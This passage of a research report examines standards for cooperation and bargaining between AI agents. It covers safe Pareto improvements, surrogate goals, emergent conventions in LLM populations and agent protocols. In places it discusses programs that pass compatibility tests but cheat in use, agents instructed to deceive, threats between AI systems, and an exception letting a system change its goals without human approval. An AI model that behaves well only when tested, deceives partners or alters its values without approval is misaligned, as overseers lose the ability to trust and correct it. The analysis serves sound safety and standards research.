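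The theorem applies to any choice of programs that makes sense to the developers given their beliefs about each other, even if those beliefs are wrong. If those programs would leave a developer below its floor, each developer expects to do at least as well with a version that includes the extra deals. When every developer uses such a version, each gets at least its floor. The theorem assumes that developers add the deals when they expect to lose nothing by it. It also assumes that they know all the payoffs and commit independently, and that nobody expects a partner to punish them for renegotiating or for adding these deals.

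The next table compares the floor with the payoffs from a mismatch and from a fair shared coin.

| Game | Mismatch | Floor | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project, plans A and B | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| B/S example | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 3, 1.5 |
| Choice of message format | −2, −2 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The floor is most useful when the players agree on what is best. In the H/L game, the only efficient outcome is for both developers to use H, so each developer's floor is the full payoff of 4.

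At the other extreme, the floor can be worthless. If two companies are dividing $100 and get nothing without a deal, the efficient splits include giving all $100 to either company. Each company's floor is then zero, the same as it gets without a deal. If failing to agree also started a lawsuit that cost each company $50, the floor would save them that cost. Renegotiation programs therefore protect better against destructive conflict than against missed opportunities.

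DiGiovanni and colleagues show that many rounds of renegotiation can still leave payoffs just above the floor, even though every round improves the outcome. This happens if each side expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, and so makes only tiny concessions of its own.

### When a floor makes players bargain harder

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where the theorem's three authors work, identifies a flaw in the paper's second, set-based algorithm. The extended programs offer the floor to any partner that uses the same kind of algorithm, even one that bargains harder because the offer leaves it little to lose.

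This can be serious, as the B/S example shows. Suppose each developer again chooses between insisting on its favorite scheme and accepting both. If both insist, they now get the floor instead of 0, 0.

| | Second accepts only S | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| First accepts only B | 2, 1 | 4, 1 |
| First accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Without the floor, a developer gains by insisting only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to accept both schemes. With the floor, insisting never leaves a developer worse off than being flexible, and it leaves them better off whenever the other is flexible. If both insist, they get 2 and 1, while two flexible developers with no floor would have got 3 and 1.5. An improvement that harms neither side under any fixed pair of strategies can therefore leave both worse off by changing which strategies they choose.

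The Center suggests offering the floor only to partners that don't bargain harder in response. It expects this to be a straightforward fix but has not yet confirmed it formally. It is also considering two broader conditions on a system's demands. Participation independence requires a system to make the same demands whether or not its partner takes part in the improvement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the partner would not take part. A system that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition, but it breaks the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a safety net. Researchers have not settled whether the second condition is necessary.

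The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation may also be wrong. Developers might base their demands on rough information, such as whether a partner uses safe Pareto improvements at all. A developer that refuses to use them could then demand more from every partner that does.

It is also an open question whether the theorem holds when developers don't commit simultaneously. The theorem assumes that they choose their programs independently, but one might publish its program first to influence the other's choice. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds in this case, though the Center has not yet checked the details.

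The programs must also be able to verify what a partner would have done against a different program, because otherwise they can't tell whether it has raised its demands. This is much harder for a large neural network than for a short program. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify after the fact.

The Center is also investigating whether surrogate goals could make verification easier. A developer gives its system a new goal that the principal doesn't otherwise care about, and makes the system as willing to give in to threats against this goal as to threats against the principal's real interests. An opponent that finds the new goal slightly easier to threaten will target it instead. If the opponent carries out the threat, the principal loses nothing it originally valued. Partners might only have to verify the new goal,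 not how the system would have bargained without it. But surrogate goals may work only if the system adopts them before making other bargaining commitments.

Renegotiation can't begin unless each program recognizes the other as a renegotiation program. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can check this from the form of the code. If two developers write the same procedure in different forms, their programs could fail the check, like the two CliqueBots with different wordings, and would then use their defaults.

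## What a cooperation standard has to specify

Renegotiation programs work only if each can recognize the other, so their developers have to agree on what such a program looks like. Every other scheme depends on similar details. A cooperation standard has to specify these details, because developers who choose them separately may choose differently.

The table lists eight items, with sample entries for the joint project with plans A and B.

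| Item | Sample entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What each agent sees | The other program's full code, confirmed by the server that runs it | A developer swaps in a cheating program unnoticed |
| Reasoning method | Proofs in ordinary arithmetic, up to k symbols long | One program needs a proof that the other's search can't reach |
| Shared randomness | A public random number, drawn after both programs are final | The programs toss different coins and follow different plans |
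| Payoffs and disagreement point | Each company's profit from each plan, and 1 for walking away | The same rule gives the two programs different answers |
| Rule for choosing an outcome | The Nash rule | Each program insists on its own idea of fairness |
| Fallback | Walk away after ten seconds | One program keeps waiting after the other has left |
| Version | The newest version that both programs support | Two programs follow different rules under the same name |
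| Conformance test | Matches against a published set of programs | Mistakes come to light only in real use |

### What each agent can see

Most of the schemes so far assume that each program can read or run the other. Duclaux and colleagues modelled more limited access by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program it is facing, instead of the other program's code.

In this model, a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its partner but makes any move the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can do this, their information about each other gains them nothing. The only stable outcomes, leaving aside random choices between programs, are those of the original game, such as mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

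Suppose each agent learns only which company made the other. Either company could then ship a system that defects without changing what the other agent learns. Defecting raises a company's payoff by 1 whatever the other agent does, so both companies ship defectors. The limited information matters less in the H/L game, where sharing H is an equilibrium even if the programs have no information about each other.

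A standard for games like the Prisoner's Dilemma has to require developers to disclose something that would change if their program's behavior changed. It also has to specify who confirms that each developer runs the program it disclosed.

Duclaux and colleagues also tested intermediate levels of transparency, with eight programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its partner's identity that the available information removed. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its partner was one it would cooperate with.

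When programs received information about behavior and required 80% confidence, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 for programs that required 50% confidence and full transparency for those that required certainty.

The exact figures depend on which programs are chosen and on how the unresolved pairs turn out, but they show that a standard should set disclosure and required confidence together. Information that removes 30% of the uncertainty would be enough for the programs that require 50% confidence, but not for those that require 80%.

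### How the programs reason about each other

"A proof of up to k characters" has a definite meaning only within a specified proof system. Duclaux and colleagues specified a formal language, a set of axioms, and a measure of proof length, which is the number of symbols in the proof. A standard based on proofs needs all three, plus a minimum search length. FairBots can tolerate some differences between proof systems, but PrudentBots are more sensitive to both the system and the length limit.

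A standard based on simulation needs a rule that makes the simulations stop. For games with three or more players, it could use the shared random sequence that Cooper and colleagues proposed, which consists of numbers between 0 and 1. Each program works as follows:

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε.
2. If the count is zero, it makes its opening move, such as cooperating.
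3. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, on shortened copies of the sequence. These copies have lower counts, so each simulation has fewer levels left than the one that started it.
4. It chooses its move based on what the programs did in the simulations.

These programs always stop, but their average running time can be infinite. With n players, the number of simulations grows by a factor of at least n at each level, but only n at each level are distinct. If the programs store and reuse results, three of them with ε = 0.05 need an average of 57 distinct simulations. The standard should therefore require programs to store and reuse results. It should also require a common ε, because the proof that the programs can sustain cooperation assumes one, although programs with different values still stop.

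### Why shared randomness matters

The shared sequence also helps the programs punish a cheat together. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing.
- If two hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third does.
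- If only one hires a lawyer, a defector still gets 14. If nobody defects, the pirate who hired the lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.

Suppose the programs use private random numbers, and the first pirate's program defects on 75% of its draws. The other two programs simulate it separately, so each sees a defection at most 75% of the time. If both respond by hiring a lawyer, they do so together only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate gets 9. The rest of the time it averages 13, because it gets 14 when it defects and 10 when it cooperates. Its expected payoff is

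9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75.

This is more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, it still gets about 10.66.

With a shared random sequence, the other two programs simulate the same draw, so they detect the same defection and hire lawyers together. They can also punish any program that uses private random numbers. Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation-based programs with a shared sequence can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. This is essentially the full range of payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

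Without shared randomness, no design that relies only on simulation can sustain a payoff of 10 for each pirate. A program detects a deviation only if its simulations go deeper than the level where the deviation starts. Suppose the first pirate's program reaches a certain depth at least 75% of the time and defects whenever it does. To deter this, the second pirate's program must go one level deeper at least 75% of the time. The second pirate could then defect at that deeper level, so the first pirate's program must go deeper still, and so on. This cannot continue forever, because a program that eventually stops cannot reach every depth at least 75% of the time.

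Players can use private random numbers instead of a shared source for this purpose if each player's move adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoffs, whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma in this report meets this condition, because each player either takes 1 or gives 3.

### Payoffs, beliefs and the rule for choosing

Besides the rule for choosing among efficient outcomes, the standard has to specify who supplies each payoff, in what units, and what each side gets without a deal. Each of these inputs affects the outcome differently under different bargaining rules, so naming the rule alone doesn't determine the outcome.

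Two systems with the same goal and the same rule can choose differently if their beliefs differ. Suppose both programs in the B/S example use the Nash rule, but the second developer's fallback is private. The first program estimates this fallback is worth 0, so it follows the shared coin. The second program assumes both sides value the fallback at 1, so it adopts S. They fail to match when the coin selects B, which happens half the time.

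The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this the prior selection problem. A prior is the probability a system assigns to something before it has any evidence, and many priors can be reasonable. A trained system's prior might depend on the random starting values of its neural network or on its training partners.

The damage can be much worse when one system threatens another. Suppose the target loses 4 if it gives in and 10 if the other system carries out the threat. The target doesn't know whether the other system is committed to carrying it out, so it should give in only if it thinks the probability of commitment is above 40%. A committed system makes the threat only if it expects the target to give in.

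| Threatener's estimate of the probability | Target's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | A committed system makes no threat |
| 60% | 60% | The target gives in |
| 60% | 30% | The target refuses, and a committed system carries out the threat |

In the first two rows, each side knows the other's estimate. In the last row, the threatener wrongly assumes that the target shares its estimate, and neither side wants the outcome.

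A standard could prevent the mismatch by naming the evidence both systems should use and a formula for turning it into a probability. Averaging the two systems' reported estimates would be less reliable, because the target could understate its estimate to appear less likely to give in.

### Fallbacks, versions and tests

The fallback entry has to specify when a program should stop trying to cooperate and what it should do next. It should also match the disagreement point in the payoff entry, because some rules divide the gains differently depending on the fallback.

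Two existing protocols show how versioning can work. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, connects AI applications to outside tools and data. Every MCP request includes a protocol version, and a server that doesn't support that version returns a specific error. Agent2Agent, or A2A, lets one agent delegate work to another. An A2A request without a version number is treated as version 0.3, not the latest version (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

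A cooperation standard should not default to older rules when the version number is missing, because a cheat could omit the number to exploit any flaw in those rules. It would be safer to treat a missing number as a failure to match and use the fallback.

The standard also needs a fast way to withdraw a flawed scheme. MCP keeps outdated features for at least twelve months after marking them for removal, which gives developers time to update. If a scheme had a known exploit, the same delay would let cheaters use the exploit for at least a year.

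A2A's method for choosing a connection would cause a different problem. Each agent lists its connection methods in order of preference, and the client takes the first one it supports. This works because all the methods must offer the same functions. If the list contained schemes B and S instead, the agent that published it would get the scheme it prefers whenever the client supported both.

Even a simple format is hard to follow without testing. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) reports that 65 organizations publish an Agent Card, the file that describes an A2A agent, but only ten publish one that a client following the standard can read. A2A already has a conformance kit, so publishing a test doesn't ensure that developers pass it.

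A cooperation standard has to specify tests for behavior as well as for format. Each new program could play against a fixed set of partners that includes a copy of itself, a reworded copy, a program that cheats and several approved designs. But a program that recognizes the test could behave well during it and cheat elsewhere, so testers might need to include unannounced test partners in ordinary use.

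### Standards for trained systems

Developers can write ε or a bargaining rule directly into a short program. A neural network may have no single place where its rule or its prior is stored, so developers would have to align what shapes its behavior. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives these examples:

- **A welfare function.** Developers could train their systems to maximize the same measure of joint welfare, and agree on how the systems identify and punish departures from it.
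- **A negotiation procedure.** For high-stakes disputes, the systems could report how they each understand the situation, combine these reports into one model and apply an agreed rule to it. Developers would have to specify both the method of combining and the rule.
- **Training instructions.** People who rate a system's behavior during training could follow a common manual on which bargaining behavior to approve.
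- **Behavior guidelines.** Systems that follow written instructions could receive the same text on how to act in high-stakes bargaining.

Developers could also share reward structures and training environments, or install the same bargaining module if their systems have separate parts.

Two systems that share a welfare function can still fail to cooperate. Suppose they work on the joint project repeatedly, and both learn to alternate between plans A and B because this gives the companies equal shares. If one starts with A and the other with B, they never choose the same plan. Random differences at the start of training can also make systems incompatible, even if they were trained with the same procedure.

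Written guidance is easier to share than code, but developers would need to test either one by pairing their systems. Hayler and colleagues gave language models a common instruction that helped in Cat & Dog, where the players have no conflict over who should gain more, but lowered scores in another game.

### What current agent protocols cover

MCP, A2A and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) standardize parts of how agents interact, but none specifies how agents should divide the gains from cooperation.

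| Protocol | Who it connects | What it specifies | Closest feature to a term of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | An AI application and its tools or data sources | Messages, features, versions and authorization | Each side must respect the features the other declares |
| A2A | An agent and another agent that does work for it | Agent Cards, tasks, messages and results | An agent can reject a task |
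| AP2 | A buyer's agent, a merchant and payment providers | Signed authorizations and receipts | The buyer can set limits on a purchase |

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a step called capability negotiation, in which the two sides declare which features they support, such as tools or prompt templates, but don't bargain over them. Under the same design, a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers.

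A2A is closer to the situations in this report, because it connects agents that different companies may have built. It defines four objects: the Agent Card, the task, the message and the artifact (the result of a task). A task can be in a state such as "working", "completed" or "rejected", but no state records that two agents have agreed on terms. Agents could still bargain in ordinary messages, using whatever rules their developers gave them.

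AP2 applies once the parties have agreed on a purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed records, called mandates, one for what the agent is buying and one for the payment. Both can serve as evidence in a dispute. A separate commerce protocol handles the catalog and changes to the order. A user can also sign a mandate in advance that sets the agent's goals and limits. In the B/S example, a similar record could document a side payment, but the developers would first have to agree on the amount.

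AP2 doesn't establish who an agent is, either. According to the payments company Eco, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol does this by adding a signed identity to an agent's web requests. A signed identity can help others avoid an agent known to cheat, but it doesn't show what an agent's current program will do.

Developers could build a cooperation standard on top of A2A. A2A's *Extensions* lets anyone define new data, requirements, methods and task states, which agents then list on their cards. Agents could use an extension to publish the schemes and versions they accept, so that two agents could find one they both accept.

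The extension would also have to change what agents can see. A2A gives an agent no access to its partner's model, memory, tools or plans. A developer could therefore replace a cooperative system with one that defects and leave the Agent Card unchanged. If both developers can do this, their agents will again both defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. To avoid that, the extension would have to include a way to disclose and verify behavior, or the parties would have to rely on repeated dealings or an enforceable contract.

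## Fixing the standard before deployment or letting conventions form in use

Developers could write a cooperation standard before their systems meet, or they could release the systems, see which schemes work together, and standardize those later.

### The case for agreeing early

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that today's developers are better placed to agree than the more capable systems that will follow, because the developers know less. Developers are unsure what they will want, which bargaining rule they would prefer, and what any given agreement would bring them, so the possible agreements look more alike to them. But they can be much surer that avoiding conflict is valuable, so they have a lot to gain from agreeing and little reason to fight over the terms.

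In the joint project, each plan pays one company 4 and the other 2. If neither company knows which position it will be in, each values either plan at 3, and they can settle the choice by talking. Once they are 90% sure of their positions, one company values plan A at 3.8 and plan B at 2.2, and the other values them the opposite way, so they have to bargain.

The Center adds that most people fear losses more than they value equal gains, which should make human negotiators more eager to avoid a disaster than to win a larger share. It expects AI systems to be less likely to have this bias. It also says that an agreement on a shared scheme largely enforces itself, since a developer that abandons the scheme alone only hurts itself. That applies to the choice between plans A and B, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma developers would still have to check that nobody has shipped a system that cheats.

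Another reason to agree early is that learning from experience requires failures that the parties survive. A failed negotiation between two shopping agents does little harm, but one between two powerful military systems might leave no survivors to learn from it.

The argument from ignorance gets weaker the more developers know about which standard would favor them. A company with cheap computing, for example, can already tell that it would prefer a lower ε than its rivals would. The Center presents the argument as a sketch, without evidence from real negotiations between AI developers.

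### The case for waiting

Developers who write a standard now don't know how people will use agents in a few years, which makes it easier to agree but also easier to agree on a bad standard. If they guess wrong about future use, the standard may survive anyway. The economist H. Peyton Young notes in *Social Norms* (2007) that an inefficient norm can be very hard to dislodge once everyone expects everyone else to follow it.

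Even a reasonable norm can be too uniform. In theory, the best contract between a landlord and a farmer depends on how easily the landlord can monitor the work and how each of them feels about risk. But in Illinois in the late twentieth century, more than half of farm contracts split the harvest in fixed shares, and over 90% of those gave the landlord one half, two-fifths or one-third. Customary terms save the parties a negotiation but keep them from fitting the contract to their own situation. A cooperation standard that covered everything from booking meetings to dividing territory could have the same drawback.

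Developers might also reach compatibility without planning it. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two laboratories whose early systems work badly together. Neither laboratory understands why, but both adjust their new releases until the systems work well together, and their later, more powerful systems stay compatible. This takes repeated releases and clear feedback, so it is less likely to work if AI advances quickly or in jumps. It can also fail if both laboratories switch schemes at the same time.

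### Conventions among language models

Language models can form conventions without central direction. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, put 24 agents in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five games but did not know that they belonged to a group.

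The experiment used four models, and every agent in a group ran on the same one. With three of the models, the whole group settled on one letter by round 15. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

Agents in this game could easily recover from failures to coordinate, but few conflicts between powerful systems would allow that. Two agents that kept picking letters at random would fail nine times on average before their first match, losing 450 points each, and five matches would win that back.

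The groups favored some letters over others, even when individual agents had no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is consistent with chance. After one game, they nearly always kept their letter if it had matched and switched if it had not.

The bias appeared in the third game. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while agents that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Agents therefore met M more often in later games, and M spread. A developer who tested a single agent with no history would have found no bias, so such a test may not predict which cooperation scheme a population will adopt.

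A few stubborn agents can also overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues let a group settle on one of two letters, then added agents that always used the other. The share of stubborn agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. One convention among Llama 3.1 agents was so weak that the group abandoned it without any stubborn agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

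This is a problem for anyone who plans to let conventions form in use. A company could make its preferred scheme the convention by releasing agents that never use another, and an attacker could do the same with an exploitable scheme. However, in the experiments every letter carried the same reward and each group contained copies of one model, so they don't show whether systems from rival developers would converge when each developer prefers a different scheme.

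### Local agreement without general agreement

Agents in real use deal mostly with the same suppliers, customers or colleagues rather than meeting at random, and this can split a population into groups with different conventions. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran the ten-letter game 432 times on networks of 16 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent played only with its three neighbors and remembered its last 2, 5 or 10 games. Half of the networks were decentralized, with short paths between any two agents. The other half, which the paper calls centralized, had longer paths and often tight local clusters.

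The table shows how often neighbors matched at the end of a run and how many games passed before the number of letters in use settled near its final level.

| Network | Games remembered | Final rate of matches | Games until settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralized | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralized | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralized | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Centralized networks with long memories settled fastest, but on several letters instead of one. Each cluster agreed on a letter early and then had little reason to change. On average, centralized networks kept more letters in use than decentralized ones, and longer memory increased the number in both.

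A high rate of matches can therefore hide a lasting split. If banks' agents deal mainly with other banks' agents, and hospitals' agents with other hospitals' agents, each industry could report excellent results with a different scheme. Whoever connects the two industries would face the failures. In the experiment, agents that linked separate parts of a network matched less often than their peers. Young (1996) describes the same problem with railways in *The Economics of Convention*. New South Wales and Victoria used different track gauges, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne had to undergo a mechanical switch.

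Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that designers who want a common standard should let agents mix widely and give them short memories. They also gave other models the same history as Gemini. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of 240 cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%. Models from different companies seem to learn from experience in similar ways, although Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not test them together in one network.

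### Programs that language models write and revise

Picking a letter is much simpler than writing a program that reads another program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested whether models could write such programs, starting with how well they understand code. The models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator for ten rounds. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 84% of the time even after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices, so they may struggle with schemes like ε-grounded FairBot.

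In the main experiment, two agents running on Kimi K2 each wrote a program, watched the programs play, read the opponent's code and wrote a new version. They did this ten times. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

The programs adapted to one another. From the second version on, only about 10% showed no link to the opponent's previous program. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler as the agents found that variants of tit for tat worked well, while in the Coin Game they mostly became more complex. In both games, the programs read the opponent's code most in the first round, and later versions relied more on what had happened in earlier games.

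The researchers then calculated which type of agent would spread if types with above-average payoffs kept growing. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximizers took over. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of honest cooperators and of deceivers were both stable. Agents that revise their programs in use may therefore end up in a good state or a bad one depending on where they begin, which supports setting at least a starting point in advance. The result comes from one model and two games, in which agents had complete access to their opponent's code.

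### Which conventions last when players make mistakes

Experiments like these cover a few hundred or a few thousand games. To study the longer run, theorists use a model that Young (1993) introduced in *The Evolution of Conventions*. Players know only part of what others have done. They usually choose the best reply to the behavior they know about, but occasionally make a mistake. When mistakes are rare, the group typically spends almost all of its time in one convention, which theorists call stochastically stable.

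A simplified version for the H/L game shows why. Developers gain more from sharing H than from sharing L, but H is the better choice only if more than 60% of others use it. Suppose eleven developers each choose a scheme once per period. Each picks the best reply to what the group did in the last period, but has a 5% chance of picking the other scheme by mistake.

- If everyone uses H, five mistakes in the same period leave H with six users out of eleven, or 55%. L is then the better reply, and the group moves to L. This happens about once in 9,000 periods.
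- If everyone uses L, the group moves to H only after seven mistakes in the same period. This happens about once in 4.6 million periods.

In the long run, the group therefore spends about 99.8% of its time at L, although everyone would earn more at H. In two-option games like this one, the risk-dominant convention is the one that lasts. Developers who rely on experience to find the best scheme may end up with the safest one instead.

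In this model, fair conventions can also last longer than unfair ones. Young gives the example of a contract between two groups, such as landlords and tenants. The three possible contracts pay the landlord and tenant 5 and 1, 3 and 3, or 1 and 5, and both get nothing if they choose different contracts. If everyone uses the first contract, tenants earn so little that they switch to the third as soon as more than one-sixth of landlords offer it by mistake. Moving away from the equal contract takes mistakes by more than three-eighths of one group, so the equal contract lasts longest.

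In the B/S example, the model doesn't favor either scheme. With a large group of developers in each position, mistakes by one-third of one group are enough to upset either convention.

The eleven developers would take about 9,000 periods on average to move from H to L, or about 750 years if they chose a scheme once a month. With 22 developers, the average would rise to 1.9 million periods. In practice, the group would stay where it started. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history largely determines what happens in large populations where anyone can meet anyone.

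Some populations change conventions faster. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, report that convergence can be rapid when players interact in small, close-knit groups, and show that it can also be rapid in fully mixed populations. More frequent mistakes also speed up change, but they cause more failures. If the eleven developers picked the wrong scheme 20% of the time instead of 5%, the average wait at H would fall to about 20 periods, but two developers using the same convention would fail to match in 32% of their meetings, up from 9.5%.

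### Commitments that close off better methods

A poor standard does the most damage when nobody can revise it. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AI systems or their overseers might hastily make crude commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements later.

In one of the Center's examples, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment. If each system commits at a random moment within the same ten days and verification takes one day, the chance of this happening is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If verification took an hour, the chance would be under 1%. Fast verification would help less if both systems rushed to commit at the start.

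Sensible safety rules can cause the same problem. Developers might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal to draw threats away from its principal's real interests. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans. It considers the added risk minimal, but the exception depends on the system correctly judging that it can't reach anyone.

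Waiting is also risky because systems may have to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitment. The Center expects that advanced systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it isn't certain enough to ignore the risk. It plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering alternatives. It also cautions that trying to prevent hasty commitments could delay useful ones.

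The warning applies mainly to commitments that can't be undone. Developers can adopt better methods later if they can amend the published standard, but not if they have built systems that never depart from its first version. A standard could also allow systems to switch to a safe Pareto improvement whenever both sides can verify it.

### Testing systems together before release

Laboratories can get some of the benefits of experience without waiting for failures in the real world. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes training environments or tournaments in which different laboratories' systems interact before release, when a mismatch would disrupt only a test run.

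The experiments on conventions suggest that such tests should use groups of agents that have already interacted, since single agents showed no sign of the bias that later appeared in the group. The tests should also report results for every pair of systems, because a good average can hide two camps of systems that fail to cooperate with each other. They also need many games. If two systems fail in 1% of their games, a test of 100 games has a 37% chance of missing the problem, and a test of 300 games has a 5% chance.

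Rival laboratories may not want to show each other unreleased systems. A regulator could instead require each new system to pass a compatibility test with the systems already in use. Later developers would then adapt to the first one, making their systems compatible even if nobody understood the underlying problem. But the Center notes that developers could then race to deploy first, so that everyone else has to adapt to them. In the B/S example, going first doubles a developer's payoff, so each would accept some extra risk, such as a shorter safety review, to do so.

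This incentive would disappear if a public coin toss decided which system had to change whenever a new system and a deployed one failed to match in a test. The developers' expected payoffs would then be 3 and 1.5 regardless of who deployed first, minus the loss from changing a system that people already use. That loss grows with the number of users, so the rule works best soon after the first release.

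### Standards with a review date

Developers can also adopt a provisional standard and agree on a date to review it. The standard protects them from mismatches in the meantime, and the review gives them a chance to use what they learn. A review also makes it easier to switch conventions. In the example with eleven developers, a group at L that relies on trial and error moves to H only after seven simultaneous mistakes. At a review, all eleven could agree to switch on the same day.

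Agreeing at the review date is difficult because the developers will know by then who gains from each option. If they adopt S provisionally and later learn that their situation matches the B/S example, the result depends on what happens if they can't agree.

- If S continues by default, the second developer can keep its payoff of 2 by refusing every change. Even a fair coin between B and S would give it only 1.5.
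- If S expires by default, both developers face a payoff of 0 unless they reach a new agreement. Under the Nash rule they would then use the fair coin, which gives them 3 and 1.5, so the first developer has a reason to let S expire.

If the payoffs are in money and S continues by default, both developers could still gain if the first paid the second 1.5 to switch to B, leaving each with 2.5. Without payments, a standard that continues by default can change only in ways that leave neither developer worse off. If the standard expires instead, both developers risk a mismatch at every review.

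The developers should therefore settle the renewal rule and the rule for dividing gains at the start, when neither developer knows which version of each rule will favor it. Technical settings such as ε, the length of proof searches and the set of test partners are better candidates for review, because experience can show which values work. Some of these settings also affect who gains, so a review should measure how each proposed change would alter the payoffs.

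## Competing standards, network effects and lock-in

Developers may never agree on a standard, even a provisional one. Several companies could each publish their own and let adopters choose. Economists have studied such contests since the 1980s, and they still disagree about how often the best standard wins.

### Network effects and the incentive to be compatible

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Katz and Shapiro (1985) describe three sources of this effect in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*. A telephone can reach more people when more people own one, a popular computer attracts more software, and a popular car is easier to get repaired. A cooperation scheme is like the telephone because it is more useful when more potential partners use it.

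In their model, buyers choose between rival products before they know how many others will buy each one. The amount they will pay depends on how many users they expect each product to have, and in equilibrium those expectations are correct. Suppose two firms have no production costs. The keenest buyer would pay 6 for a product that nobody else used, and each cut of 1 in the price brings in one more buyer. Each expected user adds 2 to what every buyer will pay, up to 18. The model gives these results.

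| | Sales of each firm | Profit of each firm | Consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible, buyers expect equal networks | 6, 6 | 36, 36 | 72 |
| Incompatible, buyers expect the first firm to dominate | 12, 0 | 144, 0 | 72 |
| Compatible | 8, 8 | 64, 64 | 128 |

The first two rows differ only in the buyers' expectations, which determine whether the first firm earns 36 or 144.

Two equal firms would each gain 28 by becoming compatible. A dominant firm would lose 80 while its rival would gain only 64, so the rival couldn't fully compensate it for agreeing. Compatibility would still raise the total benefit to firms and consumers from 216 to 256. Katz and Shapiro prove that if compatibility has only a fixed cost, any move to full compatibility that raises the firms' joint profit also benefits society. But the firms may reject other moves that would also benefit society.

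Compatibility through a joint standard needs both firms' consent, whereas one firm can build an adapter alone. If an adapter cost 50, the excluded firm would build it to gain 64, even though the total benefit is only 40. Katz and Shapiro note that strict patent enforcement can rule out adapters and leave a joint standard as the only way to achieve compatibility.

An AI company whose agents already handle most negotiations could lose by opening its protocol to others. Smaller developers would gain the most from a common standard but have the least power to impose one.

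### How an early lead can settle a market

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how chance can decide which standard wins. Suppose developers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently adopts standard A or standard B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and each earlier adopter of a standard adds 1 to its value.

| | Value of adopting A | Value of adopting B |
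|---|---|---|
| Developer that favors A | 10 + earlier adopters of A | 7 + earlier adopters of B |
| Developer that favors B | 7 + earlier adopters of A | 10 + earlier adopters of B |

Suppose developers choose one at a time between two standards, A and B. Each developer gets a benefit of 10 from its favorite or 7 from the other, plus 1 for each developer that has already adopted the standard it chooses. At first, all developers adopt their favorite. Once A leads by more than three adopters, even developers that favor B benefit more from A. For example, if A has nine adopters and B has five, a developer that favors B gets 7 + 9 = 16 from A and 10 + 5 = 15 from B. Every later developer then adopts A too, so its lead keeps growing. This is lock-in, a state in which switching to another standard isn't worthwhile even if the other is better.

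Before lock-in, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like the score in a coin-tossing game. Assume that a developer with no preference at a lead of exactly 3 keeps its original favorite. The market then locks in when either standard leads by 4, which takes 16 adopters on average. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the process as a random walk between two barriers. If A leads by x, its chance of winning is

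(x + 4)/8.

A starts with a 50% chance, which rises to 62.5% after a single adoption and 87.5% at a lead of 3.

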